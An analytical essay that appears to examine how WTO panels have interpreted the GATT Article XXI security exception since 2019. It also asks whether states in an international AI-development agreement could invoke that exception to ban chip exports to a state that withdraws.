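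The Yaoundé conference did not settle any of this. Ministers spent a day discussing reform and reached no meaningful outcome, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). In May the American ambassador expressed disappointment that members had failed to deliver on key issues (Barloon, *WTO General Council Meeting*, 2026). In July China's ambassador warned against "tweaking" the WTO's basic principles to make existing violations look lawful. By October small delegations were complaining about the number of reform meetings, and several members wanted the talks to move from process to substance (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026). The members have not adopted the American interpretation, so a panel hearing a complaint about an AI agreement would still have to apply the 1947 wording.

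## How panels have tested security claims since 2019

Since 2019, governments have invoked a WTO security exception in disputes over Ukrainian freight, pirated football broadcasts, steel duties and labels on goods from Hong Kong. According to *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, every panel that considered whether the exception is fully self-judging has found that it is not. The panels decide for themselves whether one of the situations in Article XXI(b) exists, and let the government judge whether its measure is necessary. But they have described the required emergency in different ways, and WTO members have adopted only one of their reports.

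### Ukraine's complaint and Russia's answer

In February 2014 Ukraine's government changed, and the new government chose economic integration with the European Union over Russia's customs union. Russia annexed Crimea, fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine, and several countries imposed sanctions on Russia. The European Union and Ukraine began applying their free trade deal on 1 January 2016.

On the same day, Russia stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains from crossing its territory directly on their way to Kazakhstan. They had to go through Belarus instead and meet extra requirements on seals and registration cards. The WTO panel report *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) also describes two sets of bans. From July 2016, Russia refused transit to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan for any Ukrainian goods that faced an import duty in its customs union, and for farm products and foods on a sanctions list.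 Since November 2014, it had blocked some animal and plant products from crossing Russia by way of Belarus.

Ukraine complained in September 2016, mainly under Article V of GATT, which guarantees freedom of transit. Russia did not answer these claims on their merits. It said it had acted in response to an emergency that began in 2014, and asked the panel to record that it had invoked Article XXI and make no further findings. Russia argued that the WTO could not determine what a member's essential security interests were or whether an emergency existed.

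The United States, a third party, wanted the same result for a different reason. It accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but argued that the dispute was "non-justiciable" because no legal criteria exist for judging how a state views its own security.

### Why the panel reviewed the claim

The panel started from the general principle that a tribunal may decide how far its own jurisdiction extends. Since the WTO's dispute settlement rules make no exception for security, the panel had to rule on the security claim unless Article XXI itself removed its jurisdiction to do so.

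The panel conceded that "which it considers" could grammatically govern the three subparagraphs of Article XXI(b). It rejected that reading because the subparagraphs would then hardly limit a government's discretion, and because they concern facts that an outsider can establish. It added that under Russia's reading, a member's GATT obligations would depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will of that Member".

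The panel sought confirmation in the drafting history from 1947, including minutes of the American delegation's internal meetings that the legal scholar Kenneth Vandevelde had found in the US National Archives. The War Department's representative had proposed that each member be able to interpret the exception independently, without being subject to the planned charter's rules on disputes. The delegation rejected this proposal on 4 July 1947. Some delegates reasoned that the United States would not need unlimited freedom in practice.

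These minutes and the American document of September 1947, which supports the opposite reading, are both limited as evidence of what the treaty means because they come from a single delegation. The panel's argument from the structure of the clause is stronger and does not depend on the minutes.

The panel concluded that invoking Article XXI is not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". It also rejected the American argument that the matter was too political for a tribunal, noting that the International Court of Justice decides legal questions whatever their political background.

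### The four steps

The next panel to hear a security defence, in a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia, turned this reasoning into a list of four questions for cases under subparagraph (iii):

1. Does a war or other emergency in international relations exist?
2. Did the government take its action during that war or emergency?
3. Has the government described its essential security interests well enough for a panel to see whether the action has any link to them?
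4. Is the action so remote from the emergency that the government could not plausibly consider it necessary to protect those interests?

A panel would replace the first two questions if a state relied on subparagraph (i), on nuclear materials, or (ii), on arms and military supplies. The 2019 panel observed that the words "relating to" in those subparagraphs require a close and genuine relationship of ends and means, which a panel would assess objectively. This is a stricter link than subparagraph (iii)'s requirement that the measure be in force at the right time. All the disputes so far were decided under subparagraph (iii), so nobody knows how a panel would apply the other two to a modern product with both civilian and military uses.

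The panel in the Ukrainian case interpreted "emergency in international relations" to cover war, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, and general instability "engulfing or surrounding a state". It said that political and economic disputes between members are normal and do not count unless they give rise to defence and military interests or interests in maintaining law and public order. The panel based this limit on the other items in Article XXI(b), which deal with nuclear materials, weapons and war.

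Russia was reluctant to say which emergency it meant. At the second hearing it posed a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country that had lost control of its border, with refugees crossing and sanctions imposed without UN approval. When the panel asked how closely this matched real events, Russia cited a paragraph from Ukraine's report for a WTO review of Ukrainian trade policy. The paragraph mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the military conflict in eastern Ukraine.

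That was enough to identify the situation, and the panel readily called it an emergency. Ukraine itself had filed two UN General Assembly resolutions as evidence. The first, in March 2014, called for de-escalation and passed by 100 votes to 11. The second, in December 2016, referred to the Geneva Conventions, which apply in armed conflict. The panel added that it did not matter which state was responsible for the situation, so Russia could rely on a conflict for which the General Assembly had largely blamed it.

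The timing was simple, since Russia had introduced all the restrictions after the emergency began.

### How much a government must explain

Essential security interests are narrower than security interests in general. The panel defined them by the basic functions of a state, which are to protect its territory and people from external threats and to keep law and order at home. Each member may generally decide what those functions require in its own circumstances, but it must do so in good faith. It may not take a trade interest that it agreed to protect within the WTO and call it a security interest.

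The panel said that the further a situation is from armed conflict or a breakdown of law and order, the more specifically a government must describe the interests it is protecting. If two neighbours are exchanging artillery fire, a panel can see for itself why one of them closes the border. The government would have much more to explain if the two had only withdrawn their ambassadors over a fishing dispute.

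Russia had never stated its security interests directly, but the panel found its account "minimally satisfactory" because the emergency was close to the "hard core" of war and affected the security of Russia's border with Ukraine. Such a brief and indirect account would probably have failed if the emergency had been further from war.

The link between the measures and the security interest also had to meet a "minimum requirement of plausibility". Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade deal with the European Union. The panel agreed that they were a direct response to the deal, but called this only part of the explanation. It would not separate the trade quarrel from the emergency, because Ukraine's decision to turn towards the European Union was connected to the change of government, the conflict and the sanctions that followed. The panel found nothing implausible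 about restricting traffic across a disputed border in such a conflict.

The panel did not then ask whether the restrictions were necessary, because the words "which it considers" leave that judgment to Russia. Under Article XX, Ukraine could have proposed less restrictive alternatives, such as inspecting the lorries at the border. It had no such opportunity here, even though some trade between the two countries was still crossing that border.

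For the same reason, the panel did not need to establish a breach before looking at the exception. It still examined the transit rules in case of an appeal, and concluded that in normal times Ukraine would have made its case that all three sets of restrictions broke Article V. Russia therefore won solely because of the Article XXI exception.

Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of the debate. The losing side called the ruling important and welcomed the limits it placed on the exception, but still insisted that nothing could justify the restrictions. The European Union, Canada, Australia and Mexico also supported the panel's power to review. The winning side called the outcome "well-balanced", although the panel had rejected its main argument.

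### Saudi Arabia and the football pirates

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar. A pirate service called beoutQ then began rebroadcasting programmes from beIN, a Qatari sports network that held the rights to major football competitions. Technical reports traced the pirated signal to satellites operated by Arabsat, a company based in Riyadh. During the 2018 World Cup, Saudi municipalities promoted public screenings, several of them with images from beoutQ.

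Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, whose Article 73 contains the same exception for emergencies as GATT. The panel found two main breaches. Saudi Arabia's "anti-sympathy" measures, as Qatar called them, put Saudi lawyers at legal risk if they helped Qataris, so beIN could not find a lawyer to bring a civil case. Saudi Arabia had also failed to apply its criminal procedures to beoutQ, despite evidence that people within its jurisdiction were running the service.

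In a submission to the panel in June 2019, two months after the ruling on Russia, USTR again argued that a panel could only recognise that a government had invoked the exception. Saudi Arabia and Qatar, by contrast, both accepted the 2019 test and argued about how it applied.

Saudi Arabia called cutting all ties "the ultimate State expression" of an emergency. Qatar and Japan objected that this was circular, because a government could create an emergency by cutting relations and then cite it to justify having cut them. The European Union and Singapore argued that breaking off relations does not by itself establish an emergency, but that the events behind the break might. The panel found that a situation of heightened tension or crisis had existed since at least 5 June 2017, and said it relied on several considerations together. Besides the break, it had before it Saudi accusations that Qatar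 had repudiated regional security agreements and supported terrorism and extremism.

Qatar also complained that Saudi Arabia had described its interests in the most abstract terms. Saudi Arabia had said it aimed to protect its people, territory and institutions from terrorism and extremism. The panel accepted this, although the situation was further from armed conflict than the one in Ukraine, so the demand for a fuller explanation in such cases may be less strict in practice than it sounds.

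The panel accepted only one of the two measures as a plausible way to protect Saudi security. It found the restrictions on lawyers justified because they fitted a general Saudi policy of ending all contact with Qatar and its nationals. The failure to prosecute was unrelated to that policy, because Saudi officials could have prosecuted a pirate operating in Saudi Arabia without dealing with any Qatari. The piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries, including FIFA and England's Premier League. Brazil told the panel it could not see how allowing a copyright pirate to operate would protect any country's security.

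The United Arab Emirates had urged the panel not to "parse out" individual measures from the overall decision to cut relations. The European Union objected that concrete measures would then escape scrutiny as part of a "nebulous" larger action. The panel effectively sided with the European Union by examining the two measures separately. If a coalition cut off a state's chip supply and also imposed tariffs on its shoes, a panel would probably examine the shoe tariffs separately.

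Each government presented the result as a success. *WTO report on Saudi Arabia-Qatar case* (2020), published by the Saudi-owned outlet Al Arabiya, said the security exception had justified Saudi Arabia's actions. *Saudi Arabia found in breach of World Trade Organization obligations*, from Qatar's Government Communications Office, emphasised that a panel had rejected a security defence for the first time in the 73 years of GATT and the WTO. Saudi Arabia appealed on 28 July 2020, and antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020) notes that members could not consider adopting the report until the appeal was over. The two countries later reconciled and ended the dispute in 2022 without the report being adopted.

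### American steel duties

In March 2018 the United States added duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium from most countries. It acted under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye brought separate complaints, and on 9 December 2022 the panel issued a report on each.

The duties clearly breached GATT because they exceeded American tariff ceilings and did not apply equally to all countries. According to Fastmarkets' *WTO's first-ever national security ruling represents mixed bag for US*, the United States argued that even if the duties broke GATT, a panel could not examine them, because Washington considered them necessary for its security. The United States pointed to a worldwide surplus of steelmaking capacity, which was driving down prices and, in its view, could close mills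 that the country would need in a war.

The panel again decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It required a situation at least comparable to war in the severity of its impact on international relations. Governments had discussed excess steel capacity for years and regarded it as a serious problem, but the panel was not persuaded that its impact was that severe. The defence failed at this first step, so the panel did not have to decide whether the duties could plausibly protect American security.

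The ruling follows from the 2019 panel's view that economic differences are not enough by themselves. It also shows why the test can seem odd. A country might depend dangerously on imported steel in peacetime and would do best to prepare for a war before it starts, but subparagraph (iii) covers only action taken during the war or emergency. A government that wants to prepare earlier has to fit its measure under subparagraph (i) or (ii).

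A year later, a panel ruled against the duties Türkiye had imposed in retaliation for the American ones. Türkiye had argued that the American duties were really safeguards, a kind of temporary import protection that can give affected countries a right to respond. The panel disagreed because the United States had sought and taken the duties under Article XXI, the security exception. Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkeys Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global* (2023) reports that this "cuts against" the steel ruling, but the two are easier to reconcile than that suggests. The Turkish case depended on which provision the United States had acted under, while the steel cases decided whether it had met that provision's conditions, and a government can act under the security exception without satisfying it.

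### Labels on goods from Hong Kong

Hong Kong is a WTO member separately from mainland China. In 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory, the United States decided that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough for separate treatment. From that November, the United States required goods made in Hong Kong to be labelled as coming from China. Hong Kong complained, and a panel found in *US – Origin Marking*, issued on 21 December 2022, that the rule broke GATT's requirement to treat all members equally over marks of origin.

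The United States pointed to the erosion of freedoms and democratic institutions in Hong Kong, and to the concern other governments had expressed. The panel did not dismiss this evidence, but it held that an emergency in international relations must be of the "utmost gravity", amounting to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. Relations between the United States and Hong Kong were strained but had not reached that level, because the two were still trading and cooperating in many areas.

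This sounds considerably stricter than the 2019 wording, "heightened tension or crisis", which alone would have given the United States a respectable argument about Hong Kong. The results are more consistent than the definitions, though. Panels found an emergency where there was armed conflict and where four governments had broken off relations with a neighbour, but not where ordinary dealings continued. A government that invoked the exception against a country with which it still traded freely in most goods would probably have trouble under either definition.

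The table compares the four groups of disputes, with the two Saudi measures listed separately.

| Dispute and measure | Alleged emergency | Finding on the emergency | Outcome of the security defence | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit*: limits on Ukrainian freight crossing Russia | Conflict with Ukraine since 2014 | Existed; close to the "hard core" of war | Succeeded | Yes, April 2019 |
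| *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights*: measures that kept a Qatari firm from hiring Saudi lawyers | Crisis with Qatar since June 2017 | Existed; heightened tension or crisis | Succeeded | No; Saudi Arabia appealed and the parties later ended the dispute |
| *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights*: failure to prosecute a broadcast pirate | Same crisis | Existed | Failed; no plausible link to the stated interests | No, as above |
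| *US – Steel and Aluminium* (four reports): duties of 25% and 10% | Global excess capacity | Did not exist; not comparable to war in its impact on international relations | Failed | No; the United States appealed |
| *US – Origin Marking*: "China" labels on goods from Hong Kong | Loss of Hong Kong's autonomy and freedoms | Did not exist; relations had not broken down or nearly done so | Failed | No; the United States appealed |

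### Disputes that produced no security ruling

A dispute between South Korea and Japan could have produced a ruling more relevant to AI chips. In July 2019 Japan tightened export licensing for three chemicals that South Korean firms used to make semiconductors and display screens, and South Korea complained to the WTO. ASIL's *New WTO Ruling on National Security in Qatar-Saudi Arabia Case* predicted that the Saudi report would influence the outcome. South Korea withdrew the complaint in 2023 as relations improved, so no panel has yet tested an export control on chipmaking materials against Article XXI.

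The reports of December 2022 appear to be the most recent in which a panel examined whether a measure met the security exception. The United States could have invoked the exception again when China challenged the domestic-content bonuses in American clean energy subsidies. According to ASIL's *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, it relied entirely on the public morals exception in Article XX, and in January 2026 the panel ruled that the bonuses broke WTO rules. By choosing that defence, the United States accepted a full examination of the measure, which it says Article XXI rules out. It is hard to know how much to infer from this choice. Perhaps its lawyers thought another security defence would fail at the first step, or perhaps they did not want to bring subsidies for solar panels under an exception they hoped to protect.

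### What an unadopted report is worth

A panel report binds the parties to the dispute only after WTO members adopt it. Adoption is close to automatic unless a party appeals, in which case it must wait until the Appellate Body rules. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that the United States is still preventing members from choosing anyone to hear appeals. The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong reports in January 2023, so they have not been adopted and it has no duty under them to change anything.

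In *Japan – Alcoholic Beverages* (1996), the Appellate Body said that unadopted reports have no legal status in the WTO system, but that a later panel may still find useful guidance in their reasoning. Adopted reports bind only the parties to the dispute, but they create legitimate expectations among members, and later panels should take them into account where they are relevant.

The adopted report in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* has the best formal standing of the security rulings, but its adoption does not mean that all members accept its reasoning. Members adopt a report unless all of them agree to reject it, and the United States attacked this one at the meeting where they adopted it. A future panel would have to be persuaded by the argument, whether or not it came from an adopted report.

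How each panel reached its view also matters more than how many reports agree. *Saudi Arabia-IP Rights and the security exception* (2020), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, observes that the Saudi panel noted broad agreement with the 2019 interpretation, restated it and applied it. Since neither party contested the interpretation, the report adds little independent support. The American cases add more, because the United States argued hard that each state alone may decide whether the security exception applies, and the panels worked through the text in detail before rejecting that argument. A lawyer for a state hit by a chip ban would cite all of these reports, while the opposing lawyer would stress that the strict definitions of an emergency come from reports with no legal status.

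### Too much review or too little

At the meeting to adopt the 2019 report, the United States said that the panel had dealt with the crucial words of Article XXI in a couple of sentences, and had looked at subparagraph (iii) without first interpreting the provision as a whole (minutes reproduced in Weiler and colleagues). The panel's discussion of the grammar was indeed short, but the 2022 panels examined it at greater length and reached the same conclusion, so this objection is now much weaker.

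The other American complaint is harder to answer. Russia had argued little except that the panel could not review its defence. The United States said that once the panel decided it could, Russia should have lost for failing to prove its case. Instead, the panel assembled a defence from Russia's hints, UN resolutions and Ukraine's own exhibits. The panel could reply that everybody knew there was a conflict, and that it would have been absurd to rule as if there were none. Still, a government whose emergency is less well known cannot count on a panel to assemble its defence.

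Other critics, including Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024) in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, argue that recent rulings concentrate on when a state may act and pay too little attention to what it does. In the Ukrainian case, the conflict allowed Russia to ban the transit of every dutiable product without explaining what danger goods such as biscuits posed. Panels can use the plausibility requirement to reject a measure with no connection to the crisis, as in the Saudi case, but not to test whether a government went much further than it needed to.

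The same emphasis can also work against a careful government. If there is no emergency, a narrow restriction on one dangerous product fails under subparagraph (iii), as a duty on all steel would. The government has no chance to argue that its measure is limited or that the danger might become serious.

A low standard of plausibility also leaves room for mixed motives. In *Separating the political from the economic*, Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021) tried to separate Russia's security claims from the economic considerations behind the transit restrictions. The panel had not attempted this because a plausible security explanation was enough, even if Russia also wanted to punish Ukraine for its trade deal. To decide which motive was stronger, the panel would have had to judge the sincerity of a government in the middle of an armed conflict, with much of the evidence secret. Its reluctance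 is understandable, but it means that a commercial advantage does not defeat a security defence once a government has shown a real emergency and a believable connection between that emergency and its trade measure.

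## Whether leaving an AI agreement could trigger the security exception

Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues observe that WTO members have so far invoked Article XXI only to defend measures taken in an emergency in international relations. The article also covers action relating to fissionable materials, action relating to military supply, and action the UN Charter requires. A government defending the chip export ban could plead all four grounds and would need only one to succeed. None of them mentions AI or withdrawal from a treaty, so the defence would depend on what the leaving state was doing, who was buying the chips and how other governments had reacted.

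### Chips and uranium

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement treats advanced chips much as nuclear treaties treat uranium. The comparison makes practical sense because both are physical inputs that a dangerous project cannot easily do without, and chips have even fewer suppliers. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

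Article XXI(b)(i) covers only action "relating to fissionable materials or the materials from which they are derived", so it does not extend to other things even if they are equally dangerous. Fissionable materials, such as uranium and plutonium, have atoms that can split and release energy. AI chips are made mainly of silicon, which is not fissionable.

The word "fissionable" names a physical property, which leaves little room to read it as covering chips. Members might still argue that old treaty language should keep up with new dangers. In *US – Shrimp*, the Appellate Body read "exhaustible natural resources" in the light of modern environmental concerns and held that it included turtles, but that phrase is broader than "fissionable". When governments wrote the WTO's services agreement in the early 1990s, they extended this ground to "fissionable and fusionable materials" by adding a word,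 and they have never added one for chips.

A narrow refusal to sell might still qualify. Nuclear weapons laboratories use powerful computers to simulate explosions, so a ban on selling chips to such a laboratory could relate to fissionable materials. That argument would not cover a ban on selling chips to a company training a language model.

### Supplying a military establishment

Subparagraph (ii) is more promising. It covers trade in arms, and also trade in "other goods and materials" carried on "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment. Whether other goods qualify depends on the purpose of the sale, not the type of product. An AI chip could be covered when an army's contractor orders it but not when a hospital does.

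The WTO panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* noted that the negotiators added "directly or indirectly" in August 1947. During those discussions, a delegate asked about iron ore that a military establishment might eventually use, in the buying country or elsewhere. The reply was that the clause would apply if the exporting member was satisfied that the transaction was meant to supply a military establishment, "immediately or ultimately". Iron ore has many civilian uses, so a chip's civilian uses would not by themselves take it outside the clause.

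The exporting government still has to identify a military purpose. Suppose the leaving state's largest cloud company rents 5% of its chips to the army. Members could probably refuse to supply the chips for that contract, but the other 95% are harder to bring within the clause. The members' best argument is that nobody can separate military from civilian chips after delivery, because a data centre can switch from translating web pages to planning air strikes without importing anything more.

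This reply would be strong if the leaving state's law obliged companies to share computing power with the army, or if chips sold to civilians there had already reached military users. Without such evidence, members would be relying only on the possibility of military use. That argument would cover nearly all trade, since armies also use steel, lorries and boots.

The breadth of the ban also matters, because "relating to" requires a close and genuine link between the measure and the military trade. When the United States defended its export controls against Czechoslovakia's complaint in 1949, it said that they applied to a narrow group of goods with possible military uses. Belfield's restriction on state-of-the-art chips would be similarly narrow, but licensing every advanced chip, as Scher and colleagues propose, would not.

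A more basic problem is that these agreements mainly address loss of control over AI, not military supply. Scher and colleagues worry most that a superintelligent system, whoever built it, could escape human control and cause human extinction. A civilian laboratory is not a military establishment, however dangerous its work. Members could argue that the army would eventually use the laboratory's models, so the laboratory's chips indirectly supply the army. That argument would be more convincing if the agreement had mentioned military uses from the start. Scher and colleagues do list some military risks, including AI capabilities that undermine nuclear deterrence and give states a reason to strike first.

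Subparagraph (ii) is especially useful because it does not require an emergency. The WTO panel in *US – Origin Marking* read the subparagraphs on nuclear materials and military supply as describing areas of action, with no test of how grave the situation must be. Members with good evidence that buyers are military could therefore refuse to sell them chips in peacetime, for as long as the military trade would otherwise continue.

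### American and Chinese export controls

The WTO dispute most similar to one over an AI chip ban has never reached a ruling. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, saying that China was using such technology to modernise its armed forces and develop weapons of mass destruction. On 12 December, China challenged the restrictions by requesting consultations at the WTO (DS615; Digital Policy Alert, *China WTO dispute against US export controls on chips*). China's commerce ministry said that the controls "threatened the stability of the global industrial supply chains" (Inquirer, *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*).

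Taiwan asked to join the consultations, citing its semiconductor industry's 26% share of global revenue in 2021. The American ambassador to the WTO, Pagán (2023), accepted the request but maintained that WTO dispute settlement could not review or resolve issues of national security. Her letter cited the security exceptions in the agreements on goods, services and intellectual property as a whole, without specifying a subparagraph, and on the American view she did not need to specify one.

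A panel that disagreed would probably find military supply a better fit than an emergency. The Taipei Times (2023) reports that the United States refused Russia's request to join the same consultations because of the invasion of Ukraine, saying it would not engage in "business-as-usual activity" with the Russian delegation. The United States was willing to consult with China, and trade in goods between the two countries had reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022. Under the standard that the *US – Origin Marking* panel had just set, US-China relations would have been hard to describe as near breakdown.

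China could have asked for a panel from February 2023, 60 days after it requested consultations. Almost four years after the complaint, no panel has ruled, and there is no public sign that China has requested one. USTR lists DS615 among the disputes against the United States but does not give its stage. China may still object to the controls but have seen little benefit in a report that the United States could appeal to a tribunal with no judges.

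American policy has also become harder to explain as a security measure. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A government may decide that a sale is safe after checking the buyer, but taking a share of the revenue does not keep the chips away from an army. If members of an AI agreement sold exemptions to the leaving state, they would have trouble showing that they had acted in good faith.

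On 16 October 2026, China published a draft that would ban or restrict exports of 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology behind AI agents that serve national defence and large models trained on sensitive national data. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces. A foreign company could therefore still send questions to such a model running in China.

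Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry presents the revision as routine and not directed at any specific country. Officials also say it will uphold international trade rules, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). China can therefore restrict AI exports on security grounds and still object to American controls that single it out. The draft supports the idea that AI technology can be a security matter, but it does little to justify a ban aimed at one state for leaving a treaty. It also concerns technology more than physical goods, so much of it may fall outside GATT.

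### From withdrawal to emergency

If members could not show a military purpose, they would have to argue that the withdrawal had created an emergency in international relations. The argument would run roughly as follows:

1. The agreement holds back a danger that threatens its members' populations.
2. A state's withdrawal makes that danger significantly greater.
3. The greater danger causes a breakdown, or something close to one, in relations with that state.
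4. Protecting people from the danger is one of the members' essential security interests.
5. Members take their trade measure during the breakdown, and it could plausibly protect that interest.

Members would not need to prove the risks of AI to rely on the security exception. The WTO panel in *US – Origin Marking* examined how far relations had deteriorated, but said it would not review the truth of the events that one side blamed for the deterioration. In that respect, the security exception is easier to meet than Article XX(b), under which a government has to present evidence of the risk itself.

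A grave danger does not necessarily damage relations between states. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, governments might cooperate more closely than ever. The French and Spanish texts of GATT refer to grave international tension where the English text refers to an emergency. Step 3 therefore depends on how governments respond to the withdrawal and does not follow from the danger alone.

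The Hong Kong dispute suggests what evidence a panel would want. The United States submitted its own laws, official statements, other governments' statements and press articles, but many of these described events inside Hong Kong without showing how they had affected international relations. The United States and Hong Kong also still had agreements on tax, parcel delivery and air services, and a 2020 US sanctions law expressly ruled out sanctions on imports from Hong Kong. An AI coalition that kept its flights, tax treaties and scientific exchanges with the leaving state would face the same objection, that continued cooperation weakens the claim of an emergency in international relations.

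A coalition member would not need its own dispute with the leaving state to invoke the security exception. The panel said that an emergency could arise in relations among a wider group of WTO members, and that a war between two countries could create one for others. A small member could therefore rely on a crisis between the leaving state and the United States if it could explain how the crisis affected its own security.

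### Four ways of leaving

If the state follows the withdrawal clause and does no new AI work, there is almost certainly no emergency. Subparagraph (iii) covers only action during an existing emergency, so it would not be enough for members to argue that other states will also leave and the agreement will collapse. Members would probably have to defend the chip controls in the draft by Scher and colleagues under the subparagraph on military supply, or under Article XX.

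If the state expelled the inspectors, members could arguably invoke the exception. They would no longer know what was happening in the state's largest data centres, and their suspicion would grow each month. This could amount to the "heightened tension or crisis" described in the 2019 report, but it might not reach the "utmost gravity" that the *US – Origin Marking* panel required. The case for invoking the exception would be much stronger if several governments had recalled their ambassadors and put forces on alert than if they had only sent letters of protest.

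The size of a forbidden training run is a poor guide to whether an emergency exists, and a panel would not infer one merely because the leaving state had slightly exceeded the agreement's cap. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They set the cap cautiously because better methods will make future models trained at that scale more capable. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both models were released in 2025 for anyone to download, and neither caused an international crisis.

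Members would have a much better case if the run were thousands of times larger and they were openly preparing to destroy the data centre, as Article XII of the draft allows. That would resemble latent armed conflict, which the 2019 panel included in its definition of an emergency. Their proof of the run might come from spies or intercepted messages, and they could try to withhold it under Article XXI(a). Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues note that no panel has explicitly defined how this right affects its review of a security defence. Members who disclosed nothing would risk failing to prove the emergency, so they might do better to rely on public signs of the crisis, such as troop movements and UN debates.

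The security exception would be easiest to invoke if a state withdrew during a military crisis. If the leaving state and a member had massed troops on their border, an emergency would exist regardless of who had caused it or what either side was doing with AI. But the withdrawal would add almost nothing to this defence, because members could have imposed the same chip ban on a state that had never joined the agreement. They would also need another justification once the crisis ended.

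### A shared danger and a long emergency

Article XXI(b) protects a member's own essential security interests. The 2019 panel included the protection of a state's population from external threats among those interests, and a threat to all humanity is also a threat to that population. The leaving state might object that a threat to everyone is not any one member's interest, but this objection is weak. Radioactive fallout, for example, threatens a state's security even if it also drifts over neighbouring states.

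It is less clear whether the threat has to be military. A laboratory might cause a catastrophe by accident. Unlike the 2019 panel, the *US – Origin Marking* panel did not require an emergency to involve defence or public order, though it expected that defence matters would normally arise. An AI accident could therefore qualify more easily under its approach.

The good faith requirement would prevent members from using the security exception to pursue some of the other aims an AI agreement might have. Scher and colleagues say that halting AI development would also prevent mass unemployment from automation. A member could not defend a ban on the leaving state's software as a security measure if its purpose was to protect office jobs, even though that may be a good reason for a treaty. Members would also have trouble invoking the exception in good faith if their own companies were building the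 systems they called too dangerous for anyone to build.

The length of the halt is another difficulty. Scher and colleagues expect it to last "potentially decades", but the 2019 report quoted a dictionary that defines an emergency as something that "arises unexpectedly and requires urgent action". Governments that planned for a danger when they signed a treaty, and have managed it for 20 years, would struggle to call it unexpected. The French and Spanish texts suit a long dispute better because they refer to grave tension, which can last for a generation. Wars can also last for many years, and subparagraph (iii) sets no deadline.

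The blog post *If I Were an Appellate Body* (2023) points out that the *US – Origin Marking* panel did not consider how long a breakdown in relations might last, and asks whether a lasting breakdown would turn Article XXI into a "non-application" clause. WTO rules let a member refuse to apply the agreements to another member, but only if it does so when one of them joins. A security defence that lasted for decades could give members much the same power against a state whose membership they had already accepted.

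The English text covers action "taken" in time of emergency, which could mean that a measure only has to be adopted during the emergency. The French and Spanish texts use words meaning "applied", which suggest that the emergency must last as long as the measure is in force. On that reading, members would have to lift the chip export ban when relations recovered, even if the leaving state's laboratories were still as dangerous.

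### What the Security Council could change

An order from the UN Security Council would avoid most of these problems, because members could then rely on Article XXI(c). The Council can give binding orders once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The threat does not have to be military. In 2014, the Council described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as a threat to international peace and security, though it did not order a trade embargo.

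All states have an obligation to stop selling AI chips to the leaving state if the Security Council "decides" in a resolution that they shall, but not if it only recommends this. An obligation under an AI treaty alone would not trigger the exception, because Article XXI(c) refers only to obligations under the UN Charter. The defence would cover only what the resolution requires, so an order to stop chip sales would not justify a 25% duty on shoes.

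A binding resolution would also have a practical benefit, because it would apply to states outside the AI agreement. A chip-exporting state that had refused to join would also have to stop selling to the leaving state, which would lose its alternative supplier.

The veto makes such a resolution hard to obtain. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, with no permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States) voting against it. A permanent member that left the agreement could therefore veto measures against itself or an ally. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. With a similar delay, sanctions could come too late to stop a dangerous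 training run that took only a few months.

Members could reduce this problem by acting before anyone leaves. When the Security Council endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, it decided that earlier UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless it voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Russia and China disputed its validity but could not stop it with a veto. If all five permanent members joined an AI agreement at the start, they could set up a similar trigger for restricting chip sales. They would have to accept that it might one day apply to them, whereas the 2015 procedure applied only to Iran.

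Without a binding resolution, members could still seek a vote in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its resolutions cannot create the trade obligation that Article XXI(c) requires, but they can help prove an emergency under Article XXI(b)(iii), as they did in the Ukrainian case.

### Which measures could plausibly protect security

Once members had established an emergency, they would need to show only that their measure was related closely enough to it to plausibly protect them. The chip export ban should pass this test easily if the emergency were a dangerous AI project or a likely war, because both use advanced chips.

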